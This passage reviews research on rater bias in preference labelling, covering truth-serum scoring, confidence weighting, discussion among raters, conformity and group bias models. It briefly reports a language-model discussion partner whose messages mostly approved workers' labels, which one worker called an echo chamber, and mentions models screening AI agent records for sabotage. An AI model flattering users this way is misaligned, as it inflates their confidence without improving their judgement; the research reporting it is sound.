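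The results give limited support for substituting one group for another. When Pandita and colleagues compared individual ratings, outsiders' predictions matched a group's actual answers about as well (0.13 to 0.18) as outsiders' own opinions did (0.15 to 0.18), so trying to take the group's view seems to have added little. The researchers tested many differences at once and warn against treating their significance tests as firm evidence.

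The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, asks each rater for their own answer and for the share of raters who will give each answer. It rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

score = log(actual share / predicted share)

The predicted share is a geometric average of the raters' predictions, and raters earn a second score for predicting accurately. Suppose 60% of raters choose an assertive wrong answer and 40% choose a hesitant right one, but the average predictions are 75% and 25%. The hesitant answer scores log(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, and the assertive one scores log(0.60/0.75), or −0.22. The right answer can be more common than predicted when the raters who spot the error expect most others to miss it, while those who miss it do not expect anyone to disagree.

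Choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one more raters give than raters predicted, can overrule a biased majority, which a vote count alone could not justify. The method needs a minority who know better. If 90% of raters wrongly choose the assertive answer and everyone predicts 90%, neither answer is surprisingly popular. An eccentric minority's answer could also win if nobody expected it.

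Prelec designed the scoring to reward honesty, but an honest rater can still be biased. Pandita and colleagues cite projects in which the method produced more honest reports on factual topics, but consider it less suitable for judging offensive posts because it assumes a single right answer. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) cites an adaptation for AI models that improved on majority voting. The adaptation relies on how the models' answers relate to each other, so its success does not show that human raters' predictions would correct preference labels.

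### Weighting by confidence

Raters can also say how sure they are. If their errors are independent and their confidence is accurate, the best weight for a vote between two answers is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the rater's probability of being right. Suppose one rater chooses A with 90% confidence, and two choose B with 60% confidence each. The weights are 2.20 for A and 0.41 for each vote for B, so A wins, with an 80% chance of being right. But if the first rater is right only 60% of the time when claiming 90% confidence, A has a 40% chance of being right, and B, the majority's choice, is the better answer to pick.

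A developer can check for such overconfidence with questions that have known answers, including some where the suspected bias points the wrong way.

One of UK AISI's open questions is whether such weighting would improve a model trained on human feedback. A related method, weighting raters by their past accuracy, has had discouraging results. It raised the accuracy of Kohli's panel only from 72.0% to 72.2%, even though known answers were available for setting the weights. In the simulation with three raters per item, weighting by estimated reliability did no better than majority voting.

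### Bias, knowledge or values

Separate ratings can show a consistent difference between groups without explaining it. The groups may be demographic or based on the ratings themselves. *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, for example, describes a method that clusters raters by how they labelled texts for racism. In either case, one group may be biased, know something the other does not, or care about different things.

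Suppose Jewish raters score a set of comments as more offensive than other raters do. They may recognise coded insults that most people miss, and Pandita and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on Independents because of this possibility. To test it, an investigator could explain the codes to the other raters and have them score the comments again. If the gap closes, it probably arose because the other raters didn't know the codes. But raters might also raise their scores simply because they were told a comment was offensive, so the investigator should include some harmless comments with equally confident but false explanations.

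Detecting bias calls for pairs of comments that differ only in the group they target. The investigator could create these from openly insulting comments and compare the scores. If raters treat an insult to their own group as worse than the same insult to another, they may be favouring their own group, or they may believe that the insult does more harm to a group that faces more violence. Asking raters separately how much harm each comment is likely to do and how much harm should count as offensive would help distinguish these explanations.

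If both groups understand the comments, respond alike to the altered pairs and expect the same harm, but still set different limits on what is acceptable, they probably differ in their values. The developer then has to decide whose limits the AI system should follow, or let it behave differently for different users.

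## Having raters discuss their disagreements

A developer often cannot tell from separate ratings why two raters disagree, so it may ask them to explain their ratings to each other. Researchers have tried this mainly with online workers who label text, and the workers usually gave more accurate answers afterwards. It is less clear whether anyone became aware of a bias, because few of the experiments checked.

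### The procedure

In a careful discussion, raters first judge alone and record their reasons. They then meet people who disagree with them, exchange arguments, and revise their answers in private. *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) used all of these steps with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

Each worker first labelled ten texts alone. An investigator needs these independent answers to count how many people the discussion led to change a right answer to a wrong one. Workers might have tried to guess the popular answer to avoid extra work later. To prevent this, the researchers gave anyone with fewer than ten disagreements more texts to label instead.

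Workers also stated how confident they were and highlighted the words that supported their label. Recording reasons before the discussion makes it harder for people to adopt someone else's reason and believe they held it all along. The recorded reason may not be why the rater chose the label, but another rater can check it, for example by seeing whether a longer answer's extra paragraphs contain anything useful.

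The software then formed groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. This limits discussion to contested items and ensures that everyone hears an opposing view. Over two rounds of written chat, each worker had to post at least two comments on every disputed text. They wrote under random pseudonyms such as "Joyful Joliot".

Finally, each worker chose a label again without seeing the others' new choices, which makes it easier to keep an unpopular view. Workers could also mark a text "irresolvable", so they did not have to pretend to agree. But the pay scheme encouraged agreement, because the researchers had promised a bonus of 50 cents for each text that the whole group labelled correctly.

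An investigator who only matches raters who disagree can miss a bias they share, because raters who make the same mistake have nothing to discuss. Suppose each of three raters has an 80% chance of choosing a longer but worse answer, independently of the others. All three will choose it 51% of the time, and those comparisons will keep the wrong label even if every discussion ends with the right answer. The raters will disagree 48% of the time, and in four-fifths of those cases the rater with the right answer will be outnumbered two to one. The investigator therefore also needs to check some unanimous verdicts, using known answers or altered pairs.

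### A single counter-argument

The simplest exchange is to show workers one argument for the answer they rejected. *MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) tested this on a task that later researchers also used. Workers read a sentence and decided whether it showed that a named person had lived in a named place. The official rules are not obvious. For example, holding national office counts as having lived in that country, but working in a city does not count as having lived there. The researchers chose 20 sentences that earlier workers had found especially hard.

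Drapeau and colleagues had 51 workers only answer the questions, while another 116 answered, wrote a justification, and then reconsidered after reading an argument for the other side. The first group was right 59% of the time, and the second group's final answers were right 71% of the time. The second group had already reached 66% before reading the opposing argument, so having to explain an answer may account for more than half of the gain. Drapeau and colleagues could not rule out that better workers were more likely to stay with the longer task.

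They then compared methods at equal cost. One set of 68 workers only answered questions, while 37 others used the full system, which prompted workers to justify their answers and showed them counter-arguments where they disagreed. The researchers repeatedly drew random samples of this work, up to a budget of $1.20 per question at five cents per task. The full system reached 84% accuracy. Without arguments, a majority vote reached 58% and a statistical model like Dawid and Skene's reached 64%. Buying more votes stopped helping after three or four workers because the majority was wrong about many of the sentences, but arguments corrected some of these shared errors.

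The 84% seems to come from a version of the system that also kept only "discerning" workers, so it reflects the selection of workers as well as the effect of arguments. Workers counted as discerning if their justifications scored highly on a readability formula that gives higher scores to longer words and sentences. In the earlier experiment, this filter barely changed the accuracy of workers' first answers but raised the accuracy of their reconsidered answers from 71% to 78%. The selected workers may have been better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

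That skill mattered because, in an early prototype, almost as many workers gave up a right answer after reading a bad argument as corrected a wrong one after reading a good argument, so the switches did little to raise overall accuracy. Showing workers an argument for each side before their first answer did not make them more accurate.

Better-written arguments persuaded more people. When the researchers wrote the counter-arguments, workers changed 46% of their answers, compared with 20% when other workers wrote them. The share of changes that led to the right answer did not differ detectably. Final accuracy was 80% with the researchers' arguments and 71% with the workers', but this difference could have been due to chance, and the test used only five sentences.

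The experiment shows that arguments can raise accuracy, but nobody recorded why workers changed their minds. The most accurate workers tended to cite the rules. One reasoned that if Bush had a secretary of state, he must have been president and so must have lived in the United States. Less accurate workers wrote things like "He was president" or relied on their own memories. This suggests that workers who switched to the right answer were often correcting a misreading of the rules.

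### Live discussion in pairs

A worker who reads a stored argument cannot question its author. *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2019) had workers who disagreed discuss the question in a live chat. Afterwards, each could be paired with someone else who disagreed with them. A worker who had changed sides could then argue with people they used to agree with, and one person with the right answer might eventually win over a majority.

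The researchers also taught workers how to argue. They rewrote the rules for the "lived in" task as five short, named points that workers could cite in the chat. Workers practised choosing the best justification from a list, with feedback on mistakes such as ignoring a rule or inferring too much. Only those who answered every test question correctly went on to the main task.

Accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points among the 38 workers who held live discussions, and by 6.8 points among 12 who saw single counter-arguments as in MicroTalk. The difference was statistically significant, but the second group was very small. Some of the advantage may also have come from extra time. Workers in the first group each spent roughly 29 minutes on about eight discussions, including waiting, while those in the second each spent about four minutes on about 17 counter-arguments.

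A second task had no detailed rulebook. Workers chose the word that was related to at least one clue but to none of the forbidden clues. In a simple example, the choices were "business", "card" and "knot", the clues were "suit" and "tie", and the forbidden clues were "corporation" and "speed". The answer is "card", because a business is related to a corporation and a knot is a unit of speed. Twelve workers solved seven harder puzzles, and discussion raised their accuracy from 66.7% to 98.8%, which would be 83 of 84 answers. There was no comparison group, so some workers might have found the answers by thinking for longer. Still, the results suggest that people can settle a disagreement without detailed rules if anyone can check the reasons.

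Chen and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why workers changed their answers. In the "lived in" task, 18% of the changes came from learning something about the rules, 3% from agreeing on what a term in the question meant, and 79% from being convinced by an argument. For the puzzles, the figures were 17%, 28% and 55%. The researchers had no category for noticing a bias. A worker who realised that they always read too much into a sentence would probably have counted as convinced by an argument, as would someone who had overlooked a word.

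Becoming aware of such a habit should also help with later questions. To test this, the researchers gave workers four new "lived in" sentences to judge alone. Those who had held discussions were right 73.9% of the time, compared with 69.3% for those who had seen counter-arguments and 66.7% for those who had done neither. The differences were not statistically significant. With so few questions, the test could have missed a modest improvement, but there is no firm evidence that the discussions improved workers' answers to later questions.

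### Discussion in threes

Workers who discuss their labels might change them just because they looked again and caught mistakes, or because they learned that others disagreed. To separate these effects from the effect of arguing, Schaekermann and colleagues had 24 workers reconsider their labels with no new information and 26 reconsider after seeing who agreed and disagreed with them. The other 316 held discussions.

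The comparison used 25 "lived in" and "died in" sentences with known answers. The researchers scored each worker by F1, which combines the share of the worker's "yes" labels that were right with the share of true "yes" cases the worker found. Workers scored significantly higher after discussion than on their first answers. They also scored higher than workers who only reconsidered their answers and workers who saw only the votes. The scores of those two groups did not differ detectably from the first-answer scores or from each other.

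These results suggest that the reasons helped and the votes alone did not. But only 26 people saw the votes, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect from them. The scoring also left out every label that a worker had changed to "irresolvable". If discussion made unsure workers more likely to choose that option, some of their errors would have disappeared from the score without being corrected.

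The gain looks much smaller in a later analysis of the published data. In *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd*, Khadar, Runningen and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy across 1,003 labels for 21 of the sentences rose from 47.2% to 48.9%, a net gain of about 17 correct labels. Some of these labels never went to discussion because there was too little disagreement, which lowers the average gain. But the same would happen to a developer who used the procedure on a whole dataset.

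The errors in that dataset were systematic. When the right answer was "no", workers said "yes" 68% of the time before the discussions and 67% afterwards. When the right answer was "yes", they said "no" only 9% of the time before the discussions. Measured against the official rules, these workers shared a strong bias towards reading too much into a sentence, which was visible only because the right answers were known. The discussions barely reduced this bias, perhaps because the people who might have pointed it out had the same tendency.

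### Disagreements that remained

Schaekermann and colleagues also ran the procedure on 40 Amazon reviews that earlier readers had found hard to classify as sarcastic or sincere. In both tasks, they counted a disagreement as resolved if everyone in the group chose the same label from the original two. Before the final choice was revealed, each worker explained the disagreement by choosing from a list of possible reasons.

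Groups were less likely to agree when their members called the case subjective, thought the definition was vague, or saw evidence on both sides. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of agreement when everyone called the case subjective were about a ninth of the odds when nobody did. The ratio was about a quarter each for a vague definition and for conflicting evidence. These figures do not establish that the problems prevented agreement, because workers gave their explanations after the discussion, and those who had failed to agree may have been more likely to call the case subjective.

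Sarcasm disputes were no harder to resolve than "lived in" disputes once the model controlled for other factors, although workers said that having a definition helped them settle the "lived in" cases and that lacking one was an obstacle with sarcasm. A clear definition helps only if people agree on how to apply it, and raters may be able to settle a sarcasm dispute without one if someone has missed an obvious joke.

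Some groups had only two active members because the third had dropped out. When groups of three split two to one, their odds of reaching agreement were about half those of pairs who disagreed. These groups of three adopted the original majority view about half the time. This does not rule out conformity, because the remaining cases included failures to agree as well as groups that adopted the minority view.

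Groups in which one member did most of the writing agreed more often, and when they agreed, they were more likely to be right. Perhaps someone who knew the answer explained it and the others accepted the explanation, though the data cannot show this. Groups that agreed were more often wrong when members said the case needed expertise. A developer should therefore not treat agreement on a technical question as proof that the group is right.

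Workers were poor at predicting where disagreements would arise. Before the discussions, they predicted that most people would disagree with them in fewer than 1% of their forecasts. On the "lived in" and "died in" sentences, they told contested cases from uncontested ones with 61% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They did no better than guessing on sarcasm. Workers who predicted disagreement were right more often than those who predicted agreement, but they missed many disputes. A developer who wants to find items worth discussing therefore needs at least two independent ratings of each item, because one rater can't be relied on to flag them.

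### Pooling several small groups

Discussion makes people less independent, which might reduce the benefit of pooling their judgements. *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2018) tested this with a live audience of 5,180 people. They first answered general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, on their own. They then agreed on answers in groups of five, and finally gave revised answers individually.

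The average of the groups' answers was more accurate than the average of the first individual answers. Combining the answers of four groups gave a better result than averaging the answers of thousands of individuals. Averaging thousands of answers removes nearly all the random error, so the groups must have reduced some of the error that remained. Keeping the groups separate also mattered, because it stopped one group's mistakes from spreading to the others.

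The result may not carry over to preference labels. A few wild guesses can distort an average of height estimates, and a group can discard them as absurd, but a choice between two outputs has no such extremes. The questions also had factual answers, and someone in a group of five might know a useful fact about the tower. If five raters all like assertive answers, a discussion among them adds no comparable information. Dividing raters into several groups would still make sense, because the developer could see whether the groups reached the same verdict for the same reasons.

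### Sending items to context or to discussion

Some items are hard to judge because the rater lacks information, and raters cannot get that information from discussion if nobody in the group has it. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, separated these items from those on which people held clear but conflicting views. Each worker marked a range of ratings they found acceptable instead of giving a single rating. The width of the range measured how ambiguous the worker found the item. To measure disagreement, the researchers calculated how much of each worker's range overlapped with other workers' ranges, then compared this with the overlap expected by chance for ranges of that width.

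For example, two workers using a scale from 0 to 10 might both give an insulting comment a range of 2 to 8. They agree that the comment is hard to rate, so they may need to see the message it replied to. If one gives a range of 1 to 2 and the other gives 8 to 9, each has a definite view, and discussion is more likely to help.

Chen and Zhang applied this to 50 word pairs, which workers rated for similarity, and 50 Wikipedia comments, which they rated for toxicity. For context, the researchers supplied example sentences for the words and the preceding message for each comment. In the discussions, small groups of workers compared their ratings and proposed a general guideline for similar cases. One group decided that statements about policies rather than people were not toxic. New workers were then shown the guidelines and rated the items.

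Context reduced the ambiguity of the most ambiguous tenth of the items by 21.4% for word pairs and 25.7% for comments. The guidelines reduced disagreement over the most disputed tenth by 22.2% for word pairs and 11.2% for comments. Each category had only five items, and some of the drop was probably chance, since items chosen for extreme scores tend to look less extreme when measured again. But the guidelines did not significantly reduce ambiguity in the most ambiguous items, and context did not significantly reduce disagreement over the most disputed ones, which suggests that each remedy had some effect of its own.

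Using either remedy on every item worked less well. The guidelines did not significantly improve results overall, and context slightly increased average disagreement, though not significantly at the researchers' chosen threshold. In a simulation, adding context to the most ambiguous items and using discussion for the most disputed ones lowered both averages, but not significantly.

This experiment measured agreement rather than accuracy, and even a bad guideline can make people agree. One group decided that opposites such as "light" and "dark" are similar, which is more a choice about what "similar" means than the correction of an error. Raters comparing AI outputs might likewise settle a dispute by deciding to prefer the fuller answer. Future raters would then disagree less, but the guidelines would now include a preference for length.

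### A language model as the discussion partner

Live discussions are hard to organise because people have to be available at the same time. Khadar and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3 Haiku, as each worker's discussion partner. The researchers told the model to hold a Socratic dialogue without using outside knowledge. It asked what the evidence was, whether anything pointed the other way, and what would change the worker's mind, but did not argue for a particular answer. Workers had to reply at least twice before keeping or changing their label.

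The 133 participants each judged one review for sarcasm and one sentence about where a person had lived or died. They changed 23.9% of their labels for the sentences and 6.2% for the reviews. Among 71 labels with known answers, accuracy rose from 53.5% to 64.8%, a net gain of eight labels. The table compares the errors with those in Schaekermann's group data, which include some items that nobody discussed.

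| Procedure | "Yes" when the answer was "no", before and after | "No" when the answer was "yes", before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion in threes | 68% → 67% | 9% → 6% |
| Dialogue with the model | 56% → 36% | 31% → 35% |

The dialogues made workers less likely to read too much into a sentence, without making them reject many more true cases. This is closer to correcting a shared bias than anything in the other experiments. However, the figures come from only 45 labels where the right answer was "no" and 26 where it was "yes". The two sets of workers also came from different websites, seven years apart, and started with different error rates, so the table cannot show that the model was a better partner than other people.

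The experiment also had no group that only wrote down its reasons, so some of the gain may have come from having to justify an answer, as in MicroTalk. *Beyond argumentation*, a study of AI dialogue and policy opinions, did compare dialogue with reflective writing. Socratic dialogue moderated extreme views on one gun-control question more than writing did, but this doesn't show that it corrects errors better.

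In the transcripts, the model usually corrected workers who had misunderstood the task, but in a few cases it misstated the rules. It told workers that a sentence must state a relationship explicitly, although the rules allowed some inferences. One participant thanked it for the clarification and came away with the wrong rule. Such advice can still raise accuracy when most errors come from inferring too much, which is a good reason to check what raters learnt as well as how many labels improved.

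Workers also became more confident, rating themselves "very sure" of 58% of their labels before the dialogue and 85% afterwards across both tasks. Messages approving the worker's label were the model's most common type, and some participants found the model too easy to persuade, with one calling it "an echo chamber". Some of the increase in confidence may therefore reflect this approval rather than better judgement, so a developer who gives more weight to confident raters should be careful with confidence ratings collected after such a dialogue.

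### Preference judgements without written rules

Most of these experiments asked questions with a known answer and a written definition, so a worker could win an argument by pointing to the relevant rule. In *Cicero*, workers cited the rules by name in 70% of the discussions. None of the experiments asked people which of two AI outputs they preferred. A rater who has to choose the "more helpful" answer may have no similar rule to cite.

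Suppose two raters disagree about whether a 600-word answer is better than a 200-word one. If their instructions are to judge only accuracy, the rater who prefers the shorter answer can ask which claims in the longer one are correct and useful, and the other may realise they were rewarding length. Without such an instruction, they may learn only that their tastes differ, or the less persistent rater may give in.

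A developer can prepare for this by splitting the preference into smaller questions. Raters can usefully argue about whether a claim is true, whether the answer followed the user's instructions, and whether a paragraph repeats an earlier one. They can check these points in the text or against a source, much as the puzzle solvers checked the meanings of words. If raters still differ over tone or detail, the developer can record that as a difference in preference without pressing them to agree.

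The developer would also need to test separately whether discussion had exposed a bias. One group of raters could discuss their disagreements while another spent the same time writing down reasons and reconsidering alone. Both groups would then judge new pairs of responses, altered to differ in, say, assertiveness. If the first group favoured assertive versions less than the second, discussion had changed the raters' habit and not just the disputed labels. The developer could check the transcripts for mentions of assertiveness, though raters might improve without being able to say why.

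None of these researchers trained a model on the revised labels to see whether it improved. Chen and colleagues suggest that for ordinary training data it may be cheaper to collect more labels, even noisy ones, and save discussion for difficult test sets or important decisions. That is sensible when the errors are mostly random, but not when the whole pool of raters shares a bias.

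## When discussion hides or spreads a bias

Discussion can also make raters more biased. They may copy the majority, push each other further in a direction they already favoured, defer to whoever sounds most confident, or agree just to finish the task. Each of these produces agreement, which a developer could mistake for a sign of better labels.

### Copying the visible majority

A rater who chose output B but sees that most others chose A has a reason to switch, because the others may know something the rater doesn't. But if everyone thinks this way, the group can converge without anyone learning anything new about the outputs.

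*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) tested what happens when people see each other's answers but not the reasons for them. The researchers asked 144 students in Zurich, in sessions of 12, to estimate six quantities, such as the length of the Swiss–Italian border. Each student answered each question five times. Between answers, they saw the group's average estimate, every member's estimates, or nothing, depending on the question. The researchers paid students for accuracy, not for agreeing.

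Students who saw other people's estimates became more confident and gave more similar estimates of their own, but the group's average did not get significantly closer to the truth. The typical first estimate was too low on all six questions, by 12% to 55%, so the students shared a bias that exchanging estimates barely reduced. Even that slight improvement may have been an accident, because a few huge guesses had inflated the averages that students saw, and copying those averages raised low estimates.

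This kind of convergence can look like progress because of a simple identity, in which every term is an average squared distance:

average individual error = error of the group's average + spread of the ratings

Suppose an output deserves a 5 and three raters give it 5, 6 and 7. Their average is 6, so the group's squared error is 1. The variance of the ratings is 0.67, and the average squared error of the individual raters is 1.67. If all three settle on 6, that average falls to 1. The raters have become more accurate on average, but the group is as biased as before, and the one rater who was right has given up the right score. A developer should be suspicious if the variance shrinks and the raters' confidence rises while the average rating barely moves.

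Seeing other people's answers can improve group decisions, as it did in a similar study cited by Girard, Pavlov and Wilson (2016) in *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*. Their own experiment suggests that the type of question matters. They had 52 students answer five questions ten times each, choosing between a right answer, a wrong one and "I am not sure". Between rounds, most students saw how many of their neighbours in a network had chosen each option.

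One question was a version of the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle. Four cards show 3, 8, red and brown, and the student must say which to turn over to test the claim that a card with an even number on one side is red on the other. The right answer is the 8 and the brown card, but many people choose the 8 and the red one. Only 25% of the students were right at first, and 27% after ten rounds. On a question about a film character's name, the share who were right rose from 37% at first to 78% at the end.

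More students started with a wrong answer on the card question (46%) than on the film question (8%). Most students who did not know the film character's name said so, then adopted the answer of those who knew it. Across all the questions, about half of the students who began unsure ended up right, compared with about a quarter of those who began with a wrong answer.

A shared bias leads many raters to the same wrong answer, which makes it more like the Wason card task. Girard and colleagues cite evidence that teams who can talk do better than individuals on this task. Developers can discourage raters from copying each other by letting them say they are unsure and by showing them each other's reasons without the vote count.

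### Moving further in a shared direction

People who lean the same way on a question often hold more extreme views after discussing it, an effect called group polarisation. One likely reason is that they mostly hear arguments for their own side. Raters who slightly prefer assertive answers might therefore strongly prefer them after a discussion.

In *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (2019), Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues tested how often this happens in two live crowds, of 3,288 and 582 people. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how acceptable a controversial action was in each of four scenarios, one of which concerned abortion after 20 weeks of pregnancy. They then discussed each scenario in groups of three for up to two minutes and wrote down either a shared rating or an X for no consensus. Finally, they rated the actions again individually.

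The average rating in the group became more extreme in 41.1% of the debates and more moderate in 42.5%, so discussion did not usually polarise people. Groups that reached consensus were less likely to become more moderate if their initial ratings were lopsided. Navajas and colleagues attribute this to the person with the middle rating, who had the most influence on the group's decision. If three people start at 0, 9 and 10, their average is 6.3, but the middle person is at 9, so the group becomes more extreme if it settles on 9.

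Discussion can make ratings more extreme without making them more biased. For example, three raters who were each a little too lenient about a false claim may be right to become harsher after comparing notes. A developer can test whether discussion has amplified a bias by giving raters altered pairs before and after it, and checking whether they favour the assertive versions more strongly afterwards. If they do, adding a rater who leans the other way should help, if the pool contains one.

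### Deferring to a confident or talkative member

In the moral debates, people with the middle rating had more influence when they were more confident. Groups were more likely to reach consensus when the people at the extremes were unsure. Nobody can say whether these groups were wrong to defer, because the questions had no agreed answer. On factual questions, deferring to the most confident person helps if that person is usually right, and otherwise spreads their errors.

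A talkative member can also keep useful information out of the discussion. In *Bias in Judgment*, Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996) cite research showing that people produce fewer ideas while others are talking, and that groups tend to neglect facts known to only one member. So if only one rater noticed a false claim in the last paragraph of an answer, that rater might never mention it.

Schaekermann and colleagues' groups were more often right when they agreed and one member had done most of the writing, so one person's dominance is not always a bad sign. Dominance is a warning sign when a rater wins nine disputes out of ten but does no better than the others on items with known answers. A developer can limit a dominant rater's influence by having everyone write down their reasons, showing them all before the discussion starts, and keeping raters' confidence scores private.

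### Agreeing to finish

Raters who earn a fixed amount per item lose money by arguing, and some will accept any answer that lets them move on. Kerr and colleagues cite an experiment in which a position gained less from having more supporters when the group cared less about the issue. In the extreme case, every position with at least one supporter is equally likely to win.

Researchers can also mistake silence for agreement, or count it as disagreement. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, analysed 100 online groups that had discussed the Wason task. About a fifth of the participants never posted a message. When Shao counted everyone's last recorded answer, 24 of the groups agreed completely, 13 of them on a wrong answer. When Shao counted only people who had posted, 57% of the groups agreed completely.

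Very short discussions are one sign that raters only wanted to finish. Another is that a rater accepts the group's label but goes back to their original view in private. Developers should therefore collect a private label after the discussion and pay raters the same whether or not they agree. They can also let groups record that they did not reach consensus, as Navajas and colleagues did.

### Why groups are sometimes more biased and sometimes less

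Kerr and colleagues found fewer than 30 studies that had compared individuals and groups on the same bias. These studies covered 15 biases, seven of them in only one study each. Results were mixed, but groups were more biased than individuals somewhat more often than the reverse. Most jury studies found that deliberation increased the influence of facts that jurors should have ignored, such as a defendant's appearance, but one found that it reduced this influence. Studies also conflicted on framing, where people choose differently depending on whether the same outcome is described as a loss or a gain.

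Kerr and colleagues explain the conflict with a model of how a group turns its members' starting positions into a decision. If p is the chance that one rater accepts an answer, the chance that a group of three accepts it is:

P = (1 − p)³d₀ + 3p(1 − p)²d₁ + 3p²(1 − p)d₂ + p³d₃

For example, d₂ is the chance that the group accepts the answer if two members initially favour accepting it. Under majority rule, d₂ and d₃ are 1 and the others are 0.

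Suppose a rater judging alone accepts a false answer 70% of the time when its tone is assertive and 50% of the time when its tone is cautious, a gap of 20 percentage points. The table shows how a discussion among three raters would change that gap.

| How the group decides | Accepts assertive version | Accepts cautious version | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater alone | 70.0% | 50.0% | 20.0 |
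| The majority wins | 78.4% | 50.0% | 28.4 |
| Either side is equally likely to win a dispute | 65.8% | 50.0% | 15.8 |
| Anyone who rejects the answer convinces the others | 34.3% | 12.5% | 21.8 |

Majority rule makes the group more biased than its members. If one person with the right answer can always convince the others, the group accepts far fewer false answers, but tone still affects its verdict slightly more than it affects a single rater's. A developer who measured only accuracy would miss the greater effect of tone.

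Majority rule can also narrow the gap. If single raters accept the two versions 95% and 75% of the time, groups accept them 99% and 84% of the time. The gap falls from 20 points to 15, although groups accept more false answers of both kinds.

Some experiments fit this model. Kerr and colleagues describe research on the conjunction error, in which people judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. Groups made this error more often than individuals when most individuals made it, and less often when few did. *Propagation of individual bias through group judgment* reports two experiments in which majority rule worked well on some problems but did not reduce individual bias on the hardest ones.

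Whether one member can correct a group or the majority wins depends partly on whether anyone can demonstrate the right answer. Members must share a way of judging answers, have enough information, and be able to recognise the right answer. The person who has it must also have the ability, willingness and time to explain it. A group checking a sum usually meets these conditions, so one member can correct the rest, but a group choosing the more helpful of two answers often doesn't, and the majority tends to win.

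A demonstration also has to meet the group's own standard of proof. Kerr and colleagues cite Galileo's inquisitors, who were sure that everything revolved around the Earth even though he could show them Jupiter's moons. Raters who all believe that longer answers are more thorough might likewise treat length as proof of quality. A single supporter of the longer answer could then persuade the whole group, even if it was worse.

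### Judgements of value

When nobody can demonstrate a right answer, groups may settle on a compromise. Navajas and colleagues found that after a group reached consensus, people at each extreme moved their private ratings towards the other extreme. This did not happen in groups without consensus, or among 98 people who rated the scenarios twice without discussion. The participants who reached consensus therefore seem to have changed their minds, and not just agreed for the sake of the group.

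Agreeing on a moderate rating doesn't make the group's ratings less biased, because the moderate view may be wrong. If a group starts at 0, 5 and 10 and agrees on 5, a developer who keeps only the 5 won't know that two members held opposite views. Developers should therefore keep the initial ratings too.

Groups can also lose distinctions that their members made alone. Rizvi (2025), in *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, had six people label social media posts for prejudice against autistic people. One version of the labels distinguished anti-autistic prejudice from prejudice against disabled people in general, and explicit prejudice from implicit. Working alone, half of the raters marked certain sentences as prejudiced against disabled people but not specifically against autistic people. When they relabelled these sentences together in a video call, they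 marked all of them as explicitly anti-autistic.

The raters also felt less confident about calling a sentence "not ableist" in front of others, and often chose "unrelated" instead. By the end of the session, they wanted only two categories, anti-autistic or not. Two-category labelling also produced the highest agreement, even after Rizvi converted the other schemes' results to two categories.

The raters may have sensibly simplified a scheme that was too hard to apply. They may also have worried that calling a sentence harmless would make them look prejudiced. The session was too small to settle this and had no comparison group. A developer could investigate by asking raters to label the same sentences privately afterwards. If the raters returned to the finer distinctions, social pressure would be the likelier explanation.

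### Biases that nobody disputes

After each round, Rizvi's raters discussed the sentences they disagreed about most. A mistake that all the raters share produces no disagreement, so it isn't discussed under this procedure, or under those of *Cicero* and Schaekermann and colleagues.

This selection problem gets worse as a shared bias gets stronger. In the earlier example of three raters who each had an 80% chance of choosing a wrong answer, the error went undiscussed 51% of the time. If each rater's chance is 90%, that rises to 73%.

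The developer can find these errors by rechecking a random sample of the unanimous labels. Suppose 10% of unanimous labels are wrong, and four-fifths of the errors favour the longer answer. An audit of 30 labels has a 96% chance of finding at least one error, but will find only three on average, too few to reveal a preference for length. An audit of 200 will find about 20 errors, about 16 of them favouring the longer answer. If errors were equally likely to favour either answer, a split that uneven would occur only about once in 85 audits. The audit has to use known answers, experts or altered pairs, not more raters from the same pool.

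A developer can also assign someone to argue against a unanimous label. Shao cites studies in which dissent made people think more broadly and helped groups combine facts that different members knew. These studies are only indirect evidence for assigned dissent, because someone told to argue against a view may be less persuasive than someone who disagrees with it. The dissenter may also argue against a correct label, and bad arguments can mislead people, as they did in the early prototype of *MicroTalk*. The developer should test the procedure on items with known answers and count how often raters switch from a correct label to a wrong one.

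### Mixed groups

Groups whose members have different biases should catch more errors. This is hard to test with people, because no two raters are identical, but researchers can compare a group of different AI models with a group of copies of one model. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) made this comparison with small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

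The models answered alone, then exchanged short messages for up to ten rounds while trying to agree. In most tasks, they then answered alone again. They estimated the number of disks in photographs of a jar, rated 100 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, looked for sabotage in 50 records of an AI agent's work, and forecast World Cup football results. In all four tasks, the answers that mixed groups agreed on had less error than the average of the same three models' initial answers. For the jars, the average squared error on a logarithmic scale fell from 0.195 to 0.164. Models that saw only each other's estimates improved less than those that discussed them.

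When groups of three copies of one model discussed the jars and the papers, their error did not fall significantly on either. This suggests the improvement came from differences between the models and not just from a second look at the question.

In three of the four tasks, however, the best model alone was more accurate than the mixed group. Google's model was best at the jars and the football, and Anthropic's was best at the papers. Since the best model varied, a mixed group is a reasonable choice for someone who does not know which model to trust. Accuracy on the papers was measured against the human reviewers' verdict, so any bias those reviewers shared counted as correct.

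A developer that wants a mixed group of raters has to find people whose errors differ. Demographic groups may be a poor guide, since Pandita and colleagues found that members of a political party agreed with each other barely more than with outsiders.

### Whether simulated raters can stand in for people

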